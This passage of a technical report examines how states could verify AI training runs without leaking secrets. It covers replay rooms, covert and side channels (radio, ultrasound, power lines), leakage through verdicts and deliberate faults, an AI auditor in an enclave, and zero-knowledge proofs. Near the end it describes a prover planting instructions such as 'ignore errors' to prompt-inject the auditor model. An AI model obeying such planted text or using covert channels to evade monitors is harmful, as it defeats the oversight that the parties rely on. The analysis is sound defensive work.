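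Independent clusters also have to produce identical results, or differences between honest runs will look like cheating. Cankaya mentions Verde, a system that gets bit-identical results from several types of NVIDIA GPU by fixing the order of additions and using more precise numbers. The prover would have to train this way from the start. The other option is to imitate the prover's chips in software, as Cankaya's program does for inference, but this would be very slow for training on ordinary processors. Even if the imitation added no extra computation, a server performing ten trillion operations per second would need more than 30 years for the 10²² operations in the hypothetical segment, and a thousand such servers would need 12 days. For large models, the verifier will probably need accelerators like the prover's.

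The verifier also has to tell accidents from cheating. Meta's records from training Llama 3 suggest about one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. Sixty replays of the trillion-weight model would keep a rack of 72 GPUs busy for about two months, or 104,000 GPU-hours, so a room with three such racks would have about six failures in that time. Most would stop the machine, but a flipped bit could produce the wrong weights without any other sign of trouble. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would let cheaters pass off violations as hardware faults.

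Cankaya wants the parties to test the room extensively beforehand so that they know what accidental errors look like. They would also agree on steps for investigating a mismatch, with more disclosure at each step, until they can decide whether it was an accident. The first step could be to rerun the segment, since a random fault would be unlikely to recur. But each later step puts more of the prover's secrets at risk, and a malicious verifier could cause faults to obtain those secrets or to send one bit with each fault. Cankaya therefore suggests a limit on the number of faults, above which the verifier's equipment comes under suspicion.

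Cankaya's paper treats installing and powering the room as open problems. Somebody has to connect the machines, and each side will suspect the other's technicians. TRIS ran on a 12-volt battery, which kept it separate from the building's wiring. A rack of current AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, so it needs a thick cable to the outside, and the power it draws varies with the calculation. Cankaya asks specialists how to supply the electricity safely.

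Training is also harder to monitor than inference. During inference, a few hundred accelerators can work behind one monitored connection that carries the questions and answers. During training, thousands of accelerators exchange gradients at every step. The parties could monitor only the traffic entering and leaving the whole cluster, but the gateway would then record little of what happens inside. They could instead monitor the internal connections, but these carry so much data that Cankaya expects the devices to record only random samples. Engineers have not yet established whether splitters work reliably at these speeds.

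Some newer training methods might make replay easier because they divide the accelerators into groups that train separately for many steps and only occasionally combine their weights. Inspectors could then replay one group's work on fewer machines. Nobody has shown this with exact replay, and the groups would have to log precisely when and how they combined their weights.

### Why deterrence protects the verifier better than the prover

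Cankaya's design does not have to make cheating impossible. It relies on the same assumption as Shavit's, that the parties are *covert adversaries* who will break the rules only if they can stay hidden. Such a party should refrain from cheating when

q × C > G

where q is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain. If detection would cost a prover ten times what it hoped to gain, anything above a 10% chance of detection should be enough.

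This works well against a prover that has to cheat repeatedly. If the verifier has a 10% chance of noticing each forbidden act and an undeclared training program requires 20 such acts, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The commitments also remain available, so better software could find a forgery years later.

A verifier that wants to steal secrets is in a much better position. It may need only one successful attempt, so the chance of detection stays at 10%. That chance could even be close to zero, because copying a file doesn't change it or cause a hash mismatch, so the prover may never find out. Randomly inspecting equipment doesn't help much either. Examining 300 devices is likely to reveal a flaw that affects 1% of them, but one rigged device in one room may be enough for the theft.

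Sastre noted in 1988 that a host's cheating and a leak of its secrets also do different kinds of harm. A few miscounted warheads would probably not matter much if the inspectors found out several days later, but if inspectors learned a secret of weapon design, the host lost it immediately and for good. CIVET's schedule reflected this difference by giving the host the last chance to examine the equipment before the measurement and making the inspectors wait until afterwards. Punishing a verifier that has copied a model's weights would not remove its copy, and what it gained might outweigh any likely punishment.

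Deterrence still offers the prover some protection. If inspections are mutual, each state is both prover and verifier, and one that steals secrets must expect the other to stop cooperating or retaliate. The prover also checks every message that leaves the room, so stealing through the official connection is very risky. These checks don't reduce the danger from a hidden path, where there may be nothing to detect.

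Cankaya accepts this difference and sets a separate standard for each side's leaks. Around the prover's own servers, it may be enough to keep hidden transmissions below a few thousand bits per second, because most forbidden work would need far more. In the replay room, where the verifier's machines read the prover's files, Cankaya would allow practically no leaks, since even a few bits could matter. At a thousand bits per second, 2 TB of weights would take about 500 years to leak, but 4 KB of hyperparameters would take only about half a minute. The replay room can be as small as three racks, so the parties can guard and shield it much more heavily than a whole data center. To protect the training methods, they would have to block radio waves, sound and signals on the power cable almost completely.

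## Physical side channels from the replay equipment

The optical splitters in Cankaya's room let the prover read every message on the official cable. But a working computer also gives off radio waves, heat and sound, shakes the floor slightly, and draws a current that varies with the calculation. Each of these is a *side channel* if it carries information by accident, and a *covert channel* if someone uses it to send data on purpose. In a replay room, the most likely sender is the verifier's machine, which reads the prover's files.

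A thief also needs a receiver within range. A prover whose replay room is in its own building can make this harder by searching visitors and keeping the neighboring rooms empty. These measures help less against signals that travel outside through cables and pipes.

### Rates and distances in published experiments

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these paths. It concerns the opposite threat, a prover that smuggles data past the verifier's monitors, but the physics is the same. These are its main experimental results:

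| Path | Bits per second | Distance or obstacle | Sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio waves from memory chips | 300,000 | Point-blank | Ordinary computer |
| Radio waves from memory chips | 100,000 | 15 cm of concrete | Ordinary computer |
| Ultrasound in air | 800,000 | 0.7 m | Purpose-built device |
| Ultrasound in air | 180,000 | 6 m | Purpose-built device |
| Vibration in steel | 17.4 million | 6.35 cm | Purpose-built device |
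| Vibration in aluminum | 2 million | 5 cm | Purpose-built device |
| Vibration through steel, fluid and steel | 19,200 | 11 cm in total | Purpose-built device |
| Power line | 1,000 | Building wiring | Ordinary computer |
| Magnetic field | 40 | 1.5 m, through a metal cage | Ordinary computer |

The radio figures come from *BitJabber*, by Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, which confirms both rates. Their program needed no administrator rights and sent its signal only by reading and writing memory in a certain rhythm. Fewer than 0.5% of the bits sent through the concrete arrived wrong. Zhan and colleagues add that, although the power-line sender needs only software, somebody has to attach a receiver to the building's wiring, a condition the survey leaves out.

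The fastest sound channel listed between ordinary computers carries 230 bits per second. The much higher rates for ultrasound and vibration depend on special transmitters, often pressed against clean, flat metal with gel. AI servers have no legitimate use for such parts, so an inspector who found one would know it was meant for covert transmission.

MIRI has only estimates for two paths, optical fiber and cooling water. An optical fiber is thinner than a millimeter, so a builder could hide one inside almost any solid object. Light in a fiber also responds to vibration, and commercial sensors use this to pick up sound over kilometers. MIRI expects a purpose-built version could carry millions of bits per second. Cooling water conducts weak electrical signals as well as sound, and might carry hundreds of thousands of bits per second.

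People can carry out more data than any of these side channels can leak. A memory card the size of a fingernail holds 1 TB, and an inspector could walk out with it in a minute. Cankaya suggests that the prover require inspectors and guards to come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another.

### How noise limits a hidden signal

The *Shannon–Hartley theorem* sets an upper limit on how fast any sender can transmit reliably over a noisy path:

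C = B · log₂(1 + SNR)

C is the limit in bits per second. B, the bandwidth, is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and determines how many separate pulses fit into a second. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is signal power divided by noise power at the receiver. A higher ratio lets the receiver distinguish more levels of strength in each pulse, and the logarithm converts the number of levels into bits.

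Suppose a power cable has a bandwidth of 10,000 Hz. If the signal has the same power as the noise, the cable can carry at most 10,000 bits per second. If the signal has 100 times the power of the noise, the limit rises only to about 66,600. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, the limit is almost proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio (C ≈ 1.44 · B · SNR), so halving the signal power roughly halves the limit.

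MIRI works out what it would take to hold a radio band of 1 GHz to 1,000 bits per second (1 kbit/s). The logarithm must then equal one millionth, which gives

SNR = 2^0.000001 − 1 ≈ 0.0000007

Engineers express such ratios in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. This one is about −62 dB, so the noise is 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

Shielding, jamming and sensors each help to push the ratio down. If P is the strongest signal that the sensors would miss, a the fraction that gets through the shield, and J the power of the jamming noise, then

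SNR ≤ P · a / J

A metal enclosure weakens the radio waves that escape from the replay equipment. Some enclosures built to NSA 94-106, a shielding specification from the US National Security Agency, weaken radio waves between 100 MHz and 10 GHz by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion in power. A millimeter of steel absorbs these frequencies almost completely, so the weak points are doors, air vents and cable openings. Slowly changing magnetic fields do pass through metal, and a side channel can use them to carry data out of the enclosure.

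A jammer increases J by filling the band with random noise. The noise has to be unpredictable, or the receiver could subtract it. MIRI puts the jammer inside the enclosure, so that the enclosure's metal also keeps the noise away from the rest of the building.

To avoid detection by sensors, a hidden sender must keep its transmit power P low. The jammer would normally drown out the sender's signal at the sensors too, but it can pause briefly while they take measurements. Alternatively, the sensors can subtract the jammer's noise, because their owner knows exactly what the jammer is sending. Engineers have used this method to reduce a radio's own noise by 39 dB with ordinary parts.

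Sound and vibration are easier to stop. A single metal panel weakens airborne ultrasound by roughly 88 dB, and spacing the racks apart on soft mounts interrupts vibration. The cooling water can fall through air into a transparent tank, which breaks the path for sound through the water and makes a hidden cable visible.

Power cables are the hardest to secure because a filter has to let the electricity through. Commercial filters usually still pass signals of several thousand hertz. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack group could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. It expects jamming to cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable, but has not tested this. MIRI thinks states would probably want to build a prototype and try to defeat it before trusting such a design.

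### What can leak at 1 kbit/s

The hypothetical trillion-weight model takes up 1 TB if the thief stores each weight in 8 bits. One replayed segment contains about 6 GB of text. The most useful settings, the data mixture and short notes on the engineering tricks might together come to 10 kB.

| Secret | At 40 bits per second | At 1 kbit/s | At 300 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | 6,300 years | 250 years | 10 months |
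| Text of one segment, 6 GB | 38 years | 1.5 years | 2 days |
| Training recipe, 10 kB | 33 minutes | 80 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

If leakage is limited to 1 kbit/s, stealing the weights would take 16 years, even if the thief could compress them to a sixteenth of their size. The same limit does almost nothing to protect the training methods.

MIRI's design is for the prover's own servers, where a leak of a few thousand bits per second is tolerable, so it leaves out magnetic and thermal channels as too slow to matter. But these channels are fast enough to leak a training recipe. The magnetic channel could send 10 kB in about half an hour, through the metal cage meant to stop radio waves. Zhan and colleagues cite a thermal channel that carries only eight bits an hour between neighboring computers, but it could still send 1.4 kB in the two months that 60 replays would take on one rack.

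### Why the replay room needs a stricter limit

The verifier can program its machine in the replay room, and that machine reads the prover's decrypted files. The verifier can therefore choose in advance which 10 kB the machine looks for and how it encodes them. The prover has to assume that the machine is programmed to find and leak valuable data.

To keep 10 kB from leaking in two months, the prover would have to limit the combined leak rate of all paths to about 0.015 bits per second. In MIRI's 1 GHz band, that would require a signal-to-noise ratio of about −110 dB, which is 48 dB lower than in the original example. Even then, five three-digit settings could leak within the first hour. The shortest secrets are so small that the prover can't rely on a rate limit alone, even though no real transmitter reaches the Shannon–Hartley limit and a signal this weak would be extremely hard to receive.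 The prover also has to search the verifier's machine for transmitters and keep receivers away.

Governments already build rooms for secret material to strict standards, many of them known by the American codename TEMPEST. These standards guard against leaks like the one the researcher Wim van Eck demonstrated publicly in 1985, when he used an antenna outside a building to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside. Cankaya considers TEMPEST-grade rooms unsuitable for mass deployment across data centers, partly because workers assemble and test the power filters mostly by hand. That matters less for a room with three racks. The standards would still need additions, because they mainly keep outsiders from picking up signals from trusted equipment, and the replay room contains a machine that may be set up to transmit.

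Three racks could run on batteries, with the power cable disconnected, while they hold the prover's secret files. At 100 kilowatts each, they would use about 7 megawatt-hours in the day it takes to replay one segment, which two of the container-sized batteries used on power grids could supply. The prover could reconnect the cable once the machines had erased its files. Battery power would remove the leakage path that is hardest to filter, though nobody appears to have tried it with AI servers.

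MIRI estimates that its defenses would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth about $32 million, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. The estimate comes from a three-week study and covers only parts, at prices that assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide. It leaves out guards and inspections, and taking apart ten racks to inspect them could destroy $40 million of equipment. MIRI also had trouble pricing the power filters, which it expects to be among the largest costs. This is a plausible first guess at the cost of limiting a data center's leaks to a few thousand bits per second, but it doesn't show what a replay room would cost.

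The cost of shielding is better compared with the cost of the whole cluster under inspection. If a developer had 800 such racks, worth $3.2 billion, 0.1% of that would pay for a $3.2 million replay room. That is over $1 million for each of the room's three racks, more than 50 times MIRI's highest figure per rack. The owner of a large cluster could therefore afford elaborate shielding for one room, while a small developer might need to share one.

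### Reading a model from the chips' emissions

Chips emit signals that depend on their work, so an eavesdropper may not need a hidden transmitter. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, concludes that attackers can use power draw, timing and memory-access patterns to reconstruct a model's architecture, extract weights and recover inputs. Two of the studies it cites examine language models whose tokens leak through the processor's *cache*, a small, fast memory that several programs may share. This attack requires the attacker's program to run on the same processor, so giving each party a separate machine would block it.

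A model's architecture is the easiest part to recover from a distance. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded radio waves from five kinds of consumer GPU running trained models. Each layer uses memory in its own pattern, which changes the strength of the waves. Their system identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy and details such as layer sizes with 94%. It worked from up to six meters away and through walls, with equipment that fits in a backpack.

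Xiao and colleagues did not try to recover weights or observe training. The signal from a rack of 72 GPUs working at once would probably be harder to interpret. But a large language model mostly repeats the same kind of layer, so an eavesdropper would need only a few numbers to describe its architecture. Anthropic withholds this information from METR, and someone in the corridor outside an unshielded replay room might be able to pick it up.

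Weights are much harder to read. In a typical attack, the eavesdropper records the chip many times while it processes known inputs, then tests which value of a weight best explains the recordings. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a tiny network with a probe held next to the chip. They also placed an antenna one meter from an RTX 4090 GPU running Llama 3.2 1B, with glass in between. After two million recordings, the correct value of a weight ranked near the top of 5,106 candidates, but only because they assumed they already knew seven related weights. Horvath and colleagues say the distant attack is not yet practical and that metal shielding would stop it.

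The newest results suggest that stealing a whole model this way is not yet feasible. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an eavesdropper with noise-free measurements. The eavesdropper needed 5,000 recordings to make a working copy of a network with eight layers, and 20,000 for one with 11 layers. For ResNet-18, an image model with 21 layers by their count, even 200,000 were not enough. With realistic noise, the first layer alone required more than ten million. Errors in early layers make later ones harder to recover, and deeper layers produce less varied data, which gives the eavesdropper less information.

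Training makes it harder for an outside eavesdropper to recover the weights, because the weights change after every step and the eavesdropper doesn't know the prover's text. But each weight is used on millions of tokens within one step, and Horvath and colleagues showed that combining several calculations with the same weight speeds up an attack. The eavesdropper would still have to guess the inputs as well as the weights.

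These obstacles disappear when the finished model is tested in the room. The weights stay fixed, and the verifier may have written the test questions, in which case it knows the inputs and could repeat them as often as the rules allow. The prover could agree to a maximum number of questions and forbid repeats. Horvath and colleagues also suggest shuffling the order of the calculations, but if this changed the order in which the chip adds numbers, the rounding would differ and the results might no longer match exactly. Shielding doesn't affect the rounding, so the tests should run in the same protected room as the replay.

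## What the verdict itself reveals

A replay room that stopped every cable, radio wave and vibration from leaking would still have to release its answers. If the room gives k answers, each with m possible values, there are mᵏ possible sequences of answers. The whole sequence can therefore tell the verifier at most

log₂(mᵏ) = k · log₂(m)

bits. This limit holds however cleverly the verifier chooses its questions, even if each question depends on the last answer.

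Replaying whole segments produces few verdicts, and 60 pass-or-fail verdicts can carry at most 60 bits. Checking smaller pieces of work produces more verdicts. Cankaya, whose design covers inference as well as training, expects automated screening of millions of pieces a day. Even 10,000 checks a day, each with four possible verdicts, could carry 20,000 bits, or 2.5 kB. At that rate, a 10 kB training recipe could leak in four days.

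The parties have to count every outcome that the verifier can tell apart, including those missing from the official list. A check in Cankaya's room can end in a pass, a missing file, a replay that doesn't match, or a disagreement between the clusters. These four outcomes can reveal up to 2 bits. If the room could also release each answer at any of 1,000 distinguishable moments, the timing would add about 10 bits. Cankaya would also keep timestamps out of the messages from the data center's monitors, because the last digits could hide data that nobody can check. Each side would instead time the messages as they arrive.

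The actual leak should usually be smaller than the limit, because the prover's own cluster recomputes every answer and would detect an invented one. The verifier can still deliberately make its cluster's answers differ from the prover's, or ask questions whose correct answers reveal secrets.

### Deliberate faults

*Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis* (Yen and Joye, 2000) describes a related attack on security chips such as smart cards. Other researchers had suggested that a card check its results and withhold wrong ones, so that an attacker who disturbed the chip would learn nothing. Yen and Joye pointed out that the attacker still learns whether the result was correct. If the disturbed step matters only when a certain bit of the secret key is 1, a correct result means the bit is 0. Bettale, Montoya and Renault call such techniques safe-error attacks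 and consider them particularly powerful.

The verifier's cluster in a replay room has already read the prover's files, so it can leak information without disturbing anything. The verifier could program it to report a mismatch on the next check if the learning rate starts with a 3. Its report would then differ from those of the other clusters, no message would leave the room, and the verifier would learn the digit from the missing message.

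In setting a limit on faults, Cankaya counts one bit for each. That is correct for a single check that either fails or doesn't. In a long series, however, the verifier also learns which checks failed. To send 13 bits with one fault, its cluster could read them as a number between 0 and 8,191 and fail the check with that number. Ten faults can fall among 10,000 checks in C(10,000, 10) different ways, so together they can carry

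log₂ C(10,000, 10) ≈ 111 bits

This is about 11 bits per fault, and more than twice the 50 bits needed for five three-digit hyperparameters.

| Faults tolerated in 10,000 checks | Bits at one per fault | Bits if the verifier sees which checks failed | Bits if it sees only the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 60 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 111 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 803 | 6.7 |

A leakage budget should therefore count the different records the verifier could end up with. If N records are possible while the prover obeys every rule, the budget has to cover log₂(N) bits. An honest prover should pass every check, so any other pattern of results is leakage. The budget also has to cover retries and all inspections for as long as the secrets keep their value. Otherwise the verifier could start each inspection with a new budget. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage, if any, would be acceptable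 from technical failures and retries.

Releasing the results only at the end of each day, as a total number of faults, would reduce the information that ten faults reveal from 111 bits to 3.5. The verifier would not know which checks had failed, so the details would have to stay in the room for a later investigation.

Majority voting among models is another defense. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents a prototype in which a language model inside an enclave answers agreed questions about private data. A reader commented that an untrusted model could raise a false alarm whenever a developer used a certain training technique. The developer would win its appeal, but the verifier would already have learned that it used the technique. The reader suggested using five models from auditors in five countries and releasing only what a majority reports.

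In Cankaya's room, a majority rule would stop the verifier's cluster, acting alone, from sending information through faults. But the verifier would then have to accept a pass that its own machine had rejected, and it put that machine in the room so that it wouldn't have to trust the others.

### Screening programs as search tools

The screening programs that check compliance can search the data or examine the settings. Cankaya wants the room to accept new programs at any time and run them on old records too. But a verifier that can run any program can also use the room to search for secrets.

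Suppose the verifier wants to know the highest learning rate in a run and expects it to be between 0.00001 and 0.01. That range contains 2,700 possible values with three significant digits. The program first tests whether the rate is at least 0.00055, the middle of the list. If the true rate is 0.0003, the answer is no. It then tests whether the rate is at least 0.0000775 (yes) and at least 0.000212 (yes), which leaves 338 values. Each answer halves the list, so 12 answers are enough to find the exact rate. All 12 are true, and the prover's own cluster would confirm them.

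Under a treaty, a verifier might well ask whether a run used more than 10²⁶ operations, but if it could repeat the question with other limits, it could measure the run's size exactly. A single question could also reveal whether the opened batches contain a particular document. A program that can read the batches only has to compare the text, whereas Banaei and colleagues, working from checkpoints, needed dozens of documents to detect a whole collection.

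One remedy is to require both sides to approve every program. In *Auditor-in-a-Box*, the parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, the steps and the permitted output. The prover would learn about the test in advance, but it can't change files it has already committed to, so the warning helps it only with later runs. The prover might also reject a program because it would expose a violation, so the agreement would have to specify what happens after a refusal. A fixed list of questions, with limits such as 10²⁶ written into the treaty, would avoid repeated bargaining, but it would also let a cheater design its violations around the list.

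The parties can also limit the rate of answers. *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests an output as small as one bit a week. If the verifier could change the question every week, a year's 52 bits would still be enough to reveal five three-digit settings. If the question stayed the same, the answers would reveal little except a change in the developer's practice.

Random noise makes each answer less informative. If the room flips a yes-or-no answer with probability p, the answer carries at most

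1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.25 this is 0.19 bits, so the search for the learning rate would take about 60 questions instead of 12. But the room would also fail a quarter of honest runs, which makes noise unsuitable for verdicts. It works better for statistics, such as the share of documents that a screening program flagged. Both sides would have to generate the noise together, since either side alone could hide a message in it. The room would also have to give the same noisy answer whenever the verifier repeated a question, or the verifier could average the noise away.

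### An AI auditor with four possible answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) combines several of these limits in a prototype. The verifier writes true-or-false questions about files it can't see, and a language model in an enclave reads the files and answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

The prover first hashes all its files. For each question, the AI auditor may list, search and open files up to an agreed number of times, and the audit stops if a file doesn't match its hash. The prover and the auditor both sign a running record of what the auditor has read. A simple filter outside the language model blocks every output except the four permitted words in lower case, so a verifier that tricked the model into printing source code would still receive only one of those words.

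With 40 questions and 2 bits per answer, a session can leak at most 80 bits. Rowstron concludes that a verifier could not feasibly reconstruct model weights or a 256-bit key. That is true of weights, but the key is safe only within one session. Over seven sessions of 40 true-or-false questions, a verifier could read the key bit by bit unless the limit covered all sessions together. A single session would be enough to extract five short hyperparameters. Rowstron mentions that the prover could approve each question in advance, which would block the more obvious searches.

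Rowstron tested the system on 21 published research programs, treating their public code as private. A second AI agent, acting for the verifier, broke five broad questions into smaller ones, such as whether the code implemented the system described in its paper. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and needed 23 to 54 of these smaller questions, so the answers in the audit with the most questions could have carried 108 bits.

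The agents found that 18 of the 21 programs fully implemented their papers, and Rowstron judged the three exceptions plausible. When the verifier's agent received the wrong paper, it correctly answered "no" for all 21. Three vaguer questions, about matters such as code quality, gave less stable results, with 18 of 63 answers changing between the two rounds although the code was the same. If the clusters in a replay room gave different answers this often, a verifier could easily hide deliberate faults among the accidental differences. To prevent this, the clusters would have to run the same model with exactly reproducible arithmetic.

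The tests used a simulated enclave and a Google model that ran outside it, so any real secrets would have reached another company. They also did little to test the leakage limit. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, it found the experiments on extracting secrets and rated them as low quality. A fixed response time would stop the auditor's speed from revealing anything, but it is only a suggestion so far.

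A dishonest prover can attack the auditor by *prompt injection*, planting instructions to the model in the files, such as "ignore errors" in a comment. Rowstron doesn't try to prevent this, because the auditor has to read the files. The signed record preserves the planted text as evidence, and the verifier can ask the auditor whether it sees signs of an attack. But the full record is encrypted so that only the prover can read it. A court could order a company to decrypt it, but a rival state could refuse. Text copied from the web may also contain such instructions by chance, which would give the prover an excuse.

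*Auditor-in-a-Box* proposes choosing at random among several models when the audit starts, so that planted text would have to fool them all. Each side could also put its own secret filter in front of the model to detect injections, but the verifier's filter could then leak bits too, through false alarms. The prototype runs in a real enclave but is not yet secure, since anyone can log in as both parties and see their data.

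### Distances, labels and error messages

A numerical result can reveal far more than a pass or fail. If the room reported the distance between the replayed and committed weights as a 32-bit number, 60 segments could carry up to 1,920 bits. With exact replay, an honest segment gives a distance of zero on every cluster. But if the clusters round differently, the last digits vary even between honest machines, and the verifier's cluster could encode a message in those digits. The room should therefore compare the distance with the agreed tolerance itself and release only a pass or fail.

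Shavit's procedure may reveal the distances between checkpoints, which are informative even if nobody manipulates them. Adam usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate η in one step, so a model with N weights can move a distance of at most about n · η · √N in n steps. If the trillion-weight model moved a distance of 10,000 in 100 steps, its average learning rate was at least about 0.0001. This lower limit would shorten the search for the exact value.

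The prover may also reveal information in its own labels. Cankaya suggests that the prover could publish a *manifest*, a list showing, for example, which hashes belong to a file download and which to a chatbot's answer. If each hash covered 1 MB and the manifest labeled 14 million of them as one training checkpoint, the verifier could infer that the model had about a trillion weights. Without labels, the verifier would have to challenge long stretches of hashes to be sure of including whole files, which would bring more secrets into the room. The prover could publish the labels but pad its files to a few standard sizes.

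Ordinary error messages are riskier because programmers write them to be informative. A crash report may include the names of custom kernels or array dimensions, which describe the model's architecture. The full report could stay inside the room, with only a numbered code released. With 16 codes, each failure would reveal at most 4 bits.

### Disclosure after a failed check

A short verdict protects the prover's secrets but can't distinguish an accident from cheating, so an honest prover may have to disclose more to clear itself.

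Cankaya proposes that the room output the hashes of suspicious data when a screening program finds a violation. The verifier would then know which files to ask about, but not what they contain. For the next stage, *Auditor-in-a-Box* describes an appeal that also takes place inside the enclave. The accused party can correct an error in the data and run the check again, or propose a second question whose answer explains the alarm. The answer might show, for instance, that a suspicious name belongs to one of the party's own products. A second question could also work for replay, but correcting the data would not, because the changed file would no longer match its commitment.

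A public log of appeals would expose a party that kept trying new excuses until one worked. In the proposal, a language model adds a few-word summary to each successful appeal. Four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry 53 bits, so a fixed list of reasons would be safer.

Such appeals would settle fewer replay disputes than *Auditor-in-a-Box* suggests. It argues that they can settle almost any dispute, since a false alarm implies that evidence exists to refute it. But if a chip flipped a bit during the original training run, the committed weights would contain the error and every later replay would fail. An honest prover might have no record of the cause.

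The prover would be better off if it had logged a hash of the weights after every step. The room could then find the first step that differs by repeatedly halving the segment, which takes seven comparisons for 100 steps. The parties could investigate that step's 16 million tokens instead of the segment's 1.6 billion. They still couldn't be certain that the error was an accident, because the prover might have altered a single step on purpose.

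More detailed verdicts make it easier to tell errors from cheating, but they also give the verifier more bits it could use to extract secrets. The agreement would therefore need to limit how often the verifier can demand more information. Once the verifier reached that limit, it would have to leave some mismatches unexplained.

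## Checking a run without giving the inspector's machines the data

The replay room needs so many limits because the verifier's machine reads the prover's files there. Two other approaches keep those files on the prover's own hardware. In *prover-side replay*, the prover repeats its work while the verifier sees only hashes, sizes and running times. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover supplies a mathematical certificate that it did the work correctly, without revealing the data. Nobody is known to have checked a large training run with either approach.

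### Replay on the prover's own machines

A prover that controls the replay machine could program it to print whatever hash the verifier expects. The verifier can still learn something if it knows exactly what has entered the machine:

1. Devices on the network cables, such as the Secure Gateway Device, hash all the traffic into and out of the prover's servers.
2. Before the work starts, the prover commits to a fixed package of model weights and code.
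3. Afterwards, the prover sorts the recorded traffic into pairs, each with an input and the output it led to.
4. The verifier picks a pair at random.
5. An isolated machine loads only the package and the input, and has to produce an output that matches the recorded hash.

The package was made before the output, so it can't contain the answer. If the machine held nothing else, a match means it computed the output from that input in the time allowed. The prover has to keep good records for this. Cankaya and colleagues suggest a table that links each prompt and answer to its hashes, so the prover can look up what to send to the replay machine.

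In 2026 Reuter and colleagues proposed using such checks to tell training from inference. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* defines a property that inference naturally has and that, the paper argues, frontier training can't have. A data center's work is *compartmentalized* if its traffic splits into pairs (x, y) such that

size(x) ≤ a, size(y) ≤ b, and operations needed to get from x to y ≤ c

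where a, b and c are agreed limits. For the hypothetical trillion-weight model, the parties might allow 2 MB in, 2 MB out and 10¹⁹ operations, which is enough to answer a prompt of a million tokens. Training doesn't fit, whether the prover declares the whole run as one computation or each step separately:

| Computation | Input | Output | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed limit | 2 MB | 2 MB | 10¹⁹ |
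| One answer to a long prompt | 2 MB | Kilobytes | Several times 10¹⁸ |
| One training step | 14 TB | 14 TB | 10²⁰ |
| The whole run | 3 TB | 2 TB | 10²⁵ |

The prover could shrink its batches to a million tokens, which would bring the text and operations for one step under the limits. But each step would still need the 14 TB training state from the previous step. That state isn't in the fixed package, and it is seven million times the input limit.

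Compression would help the prover only a little. Covenant-72B was trained on scattered machines that compressed their updates 146-fold and exchanged them every 30 steps. With the same compression, each update for a model with a trillion weights would still take about 27 GB.

The prover could also cut one gradient into 2 MB slices and declare each slice as a separate output. Every slice would pass, because the machine can recompute it from the fixed weights and the same short text. But the next training step needs new weights, so the prover would have to register a new package for every step. The agreement must therefore limit how often the prover may register one.

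Random checks make outright false outputs risky for the prover. If the verifier replays one pair in a thousand, the prover should expect to be caught after about a thousand false outputs. At 2 MB each, those outputs could carry 2 GB in total, which is 1/7,000 of a single training state.

A verifier that can't read the code learns nothing about the data or the methods. Suppose an agreement permits a training run but bans texts on biological weapons. A segment with such texts can have the same size, running time and number of operations as one without them. The verifier could compare the recorded hashes with those of known documents, but the prover can encrypt the text before it reaches the hashing device and have its own code decrypt it after hashing. The code could also ignore half the declared data or use a forbidden training method, and the replay would still match. Prover-side replay is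 therefore much better suited to enforcing a ban on large training runs than to enforcing rules on how a permitted run must proceed.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows and hides

A zero-knowledge proof can cover what happens inside the computation. Suppose a prover claims that one training step on a committed batch turned the weights with one hash into the weights with another. In outline, the two sides would proceed as follows:

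1. Software turns the step into a long list of simple equations, such as w′ = w − η · g for each weight.
2. The prover carries out the step and keeps every intermediate number. These numbers, the weights and the batch make up the secret *witness*.
3. The prover commits to the witness.
4. The verifier sends random challenges about combinations of the equations. A prover that broke even one equation would almost certainly give an inconsistent answer.
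5. The verifier checks the answers, which the prover has masked so that they reveal nothing about the witness except that it satisfies the equations.

Many systems use sumcheck for the challenges. As *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains, this method reduces checking a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds, so a billion terms take only about 30 rounds. The verifier does little work, but the prover has to go through all the remaining terms in every round, though their number halves each time. The prover also has to hash and commit to huge amounts of data.

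### What proofs cost today

*zkDL* (2023) introduced what its developers called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, which worked for models with tens of millions of weights. By 2026, VeriLoRA could prove one fine-tuning step of a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds on one GPU, but only for LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. These figures are hard to compare because the systems differ in hardware, security level, precision and input length.

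In 2026, one researcher measured a similar overhead for inference. Proving that a committed model had produced one token took over a million times as long as producing it. The models and inputs were tiny, and the proofs hid the weights but not the architecture.

Random challenges might make even this overhead manageable. A data center that reserved 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in a billion. A cheating prover could then expect to send about a billion false tokens before being caught, enough to carry a few gigabytes.

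Specialists objected that a token depends on all the tokens before it. If the proof has to cover a context of 10,000 tokens, the overhead grows by another factor of 10,000. The prover could avoid this by hashing the intermediate results that a model stores for each token, so that a proof could start from the hashed results instead of recomputing them. But a false step could then be used to smuggle out a full set of stored results, perhaps 30 kB, instead of only one token. A billion false steps would carry about 30 TB, twice the training state of the trillion-weight model.

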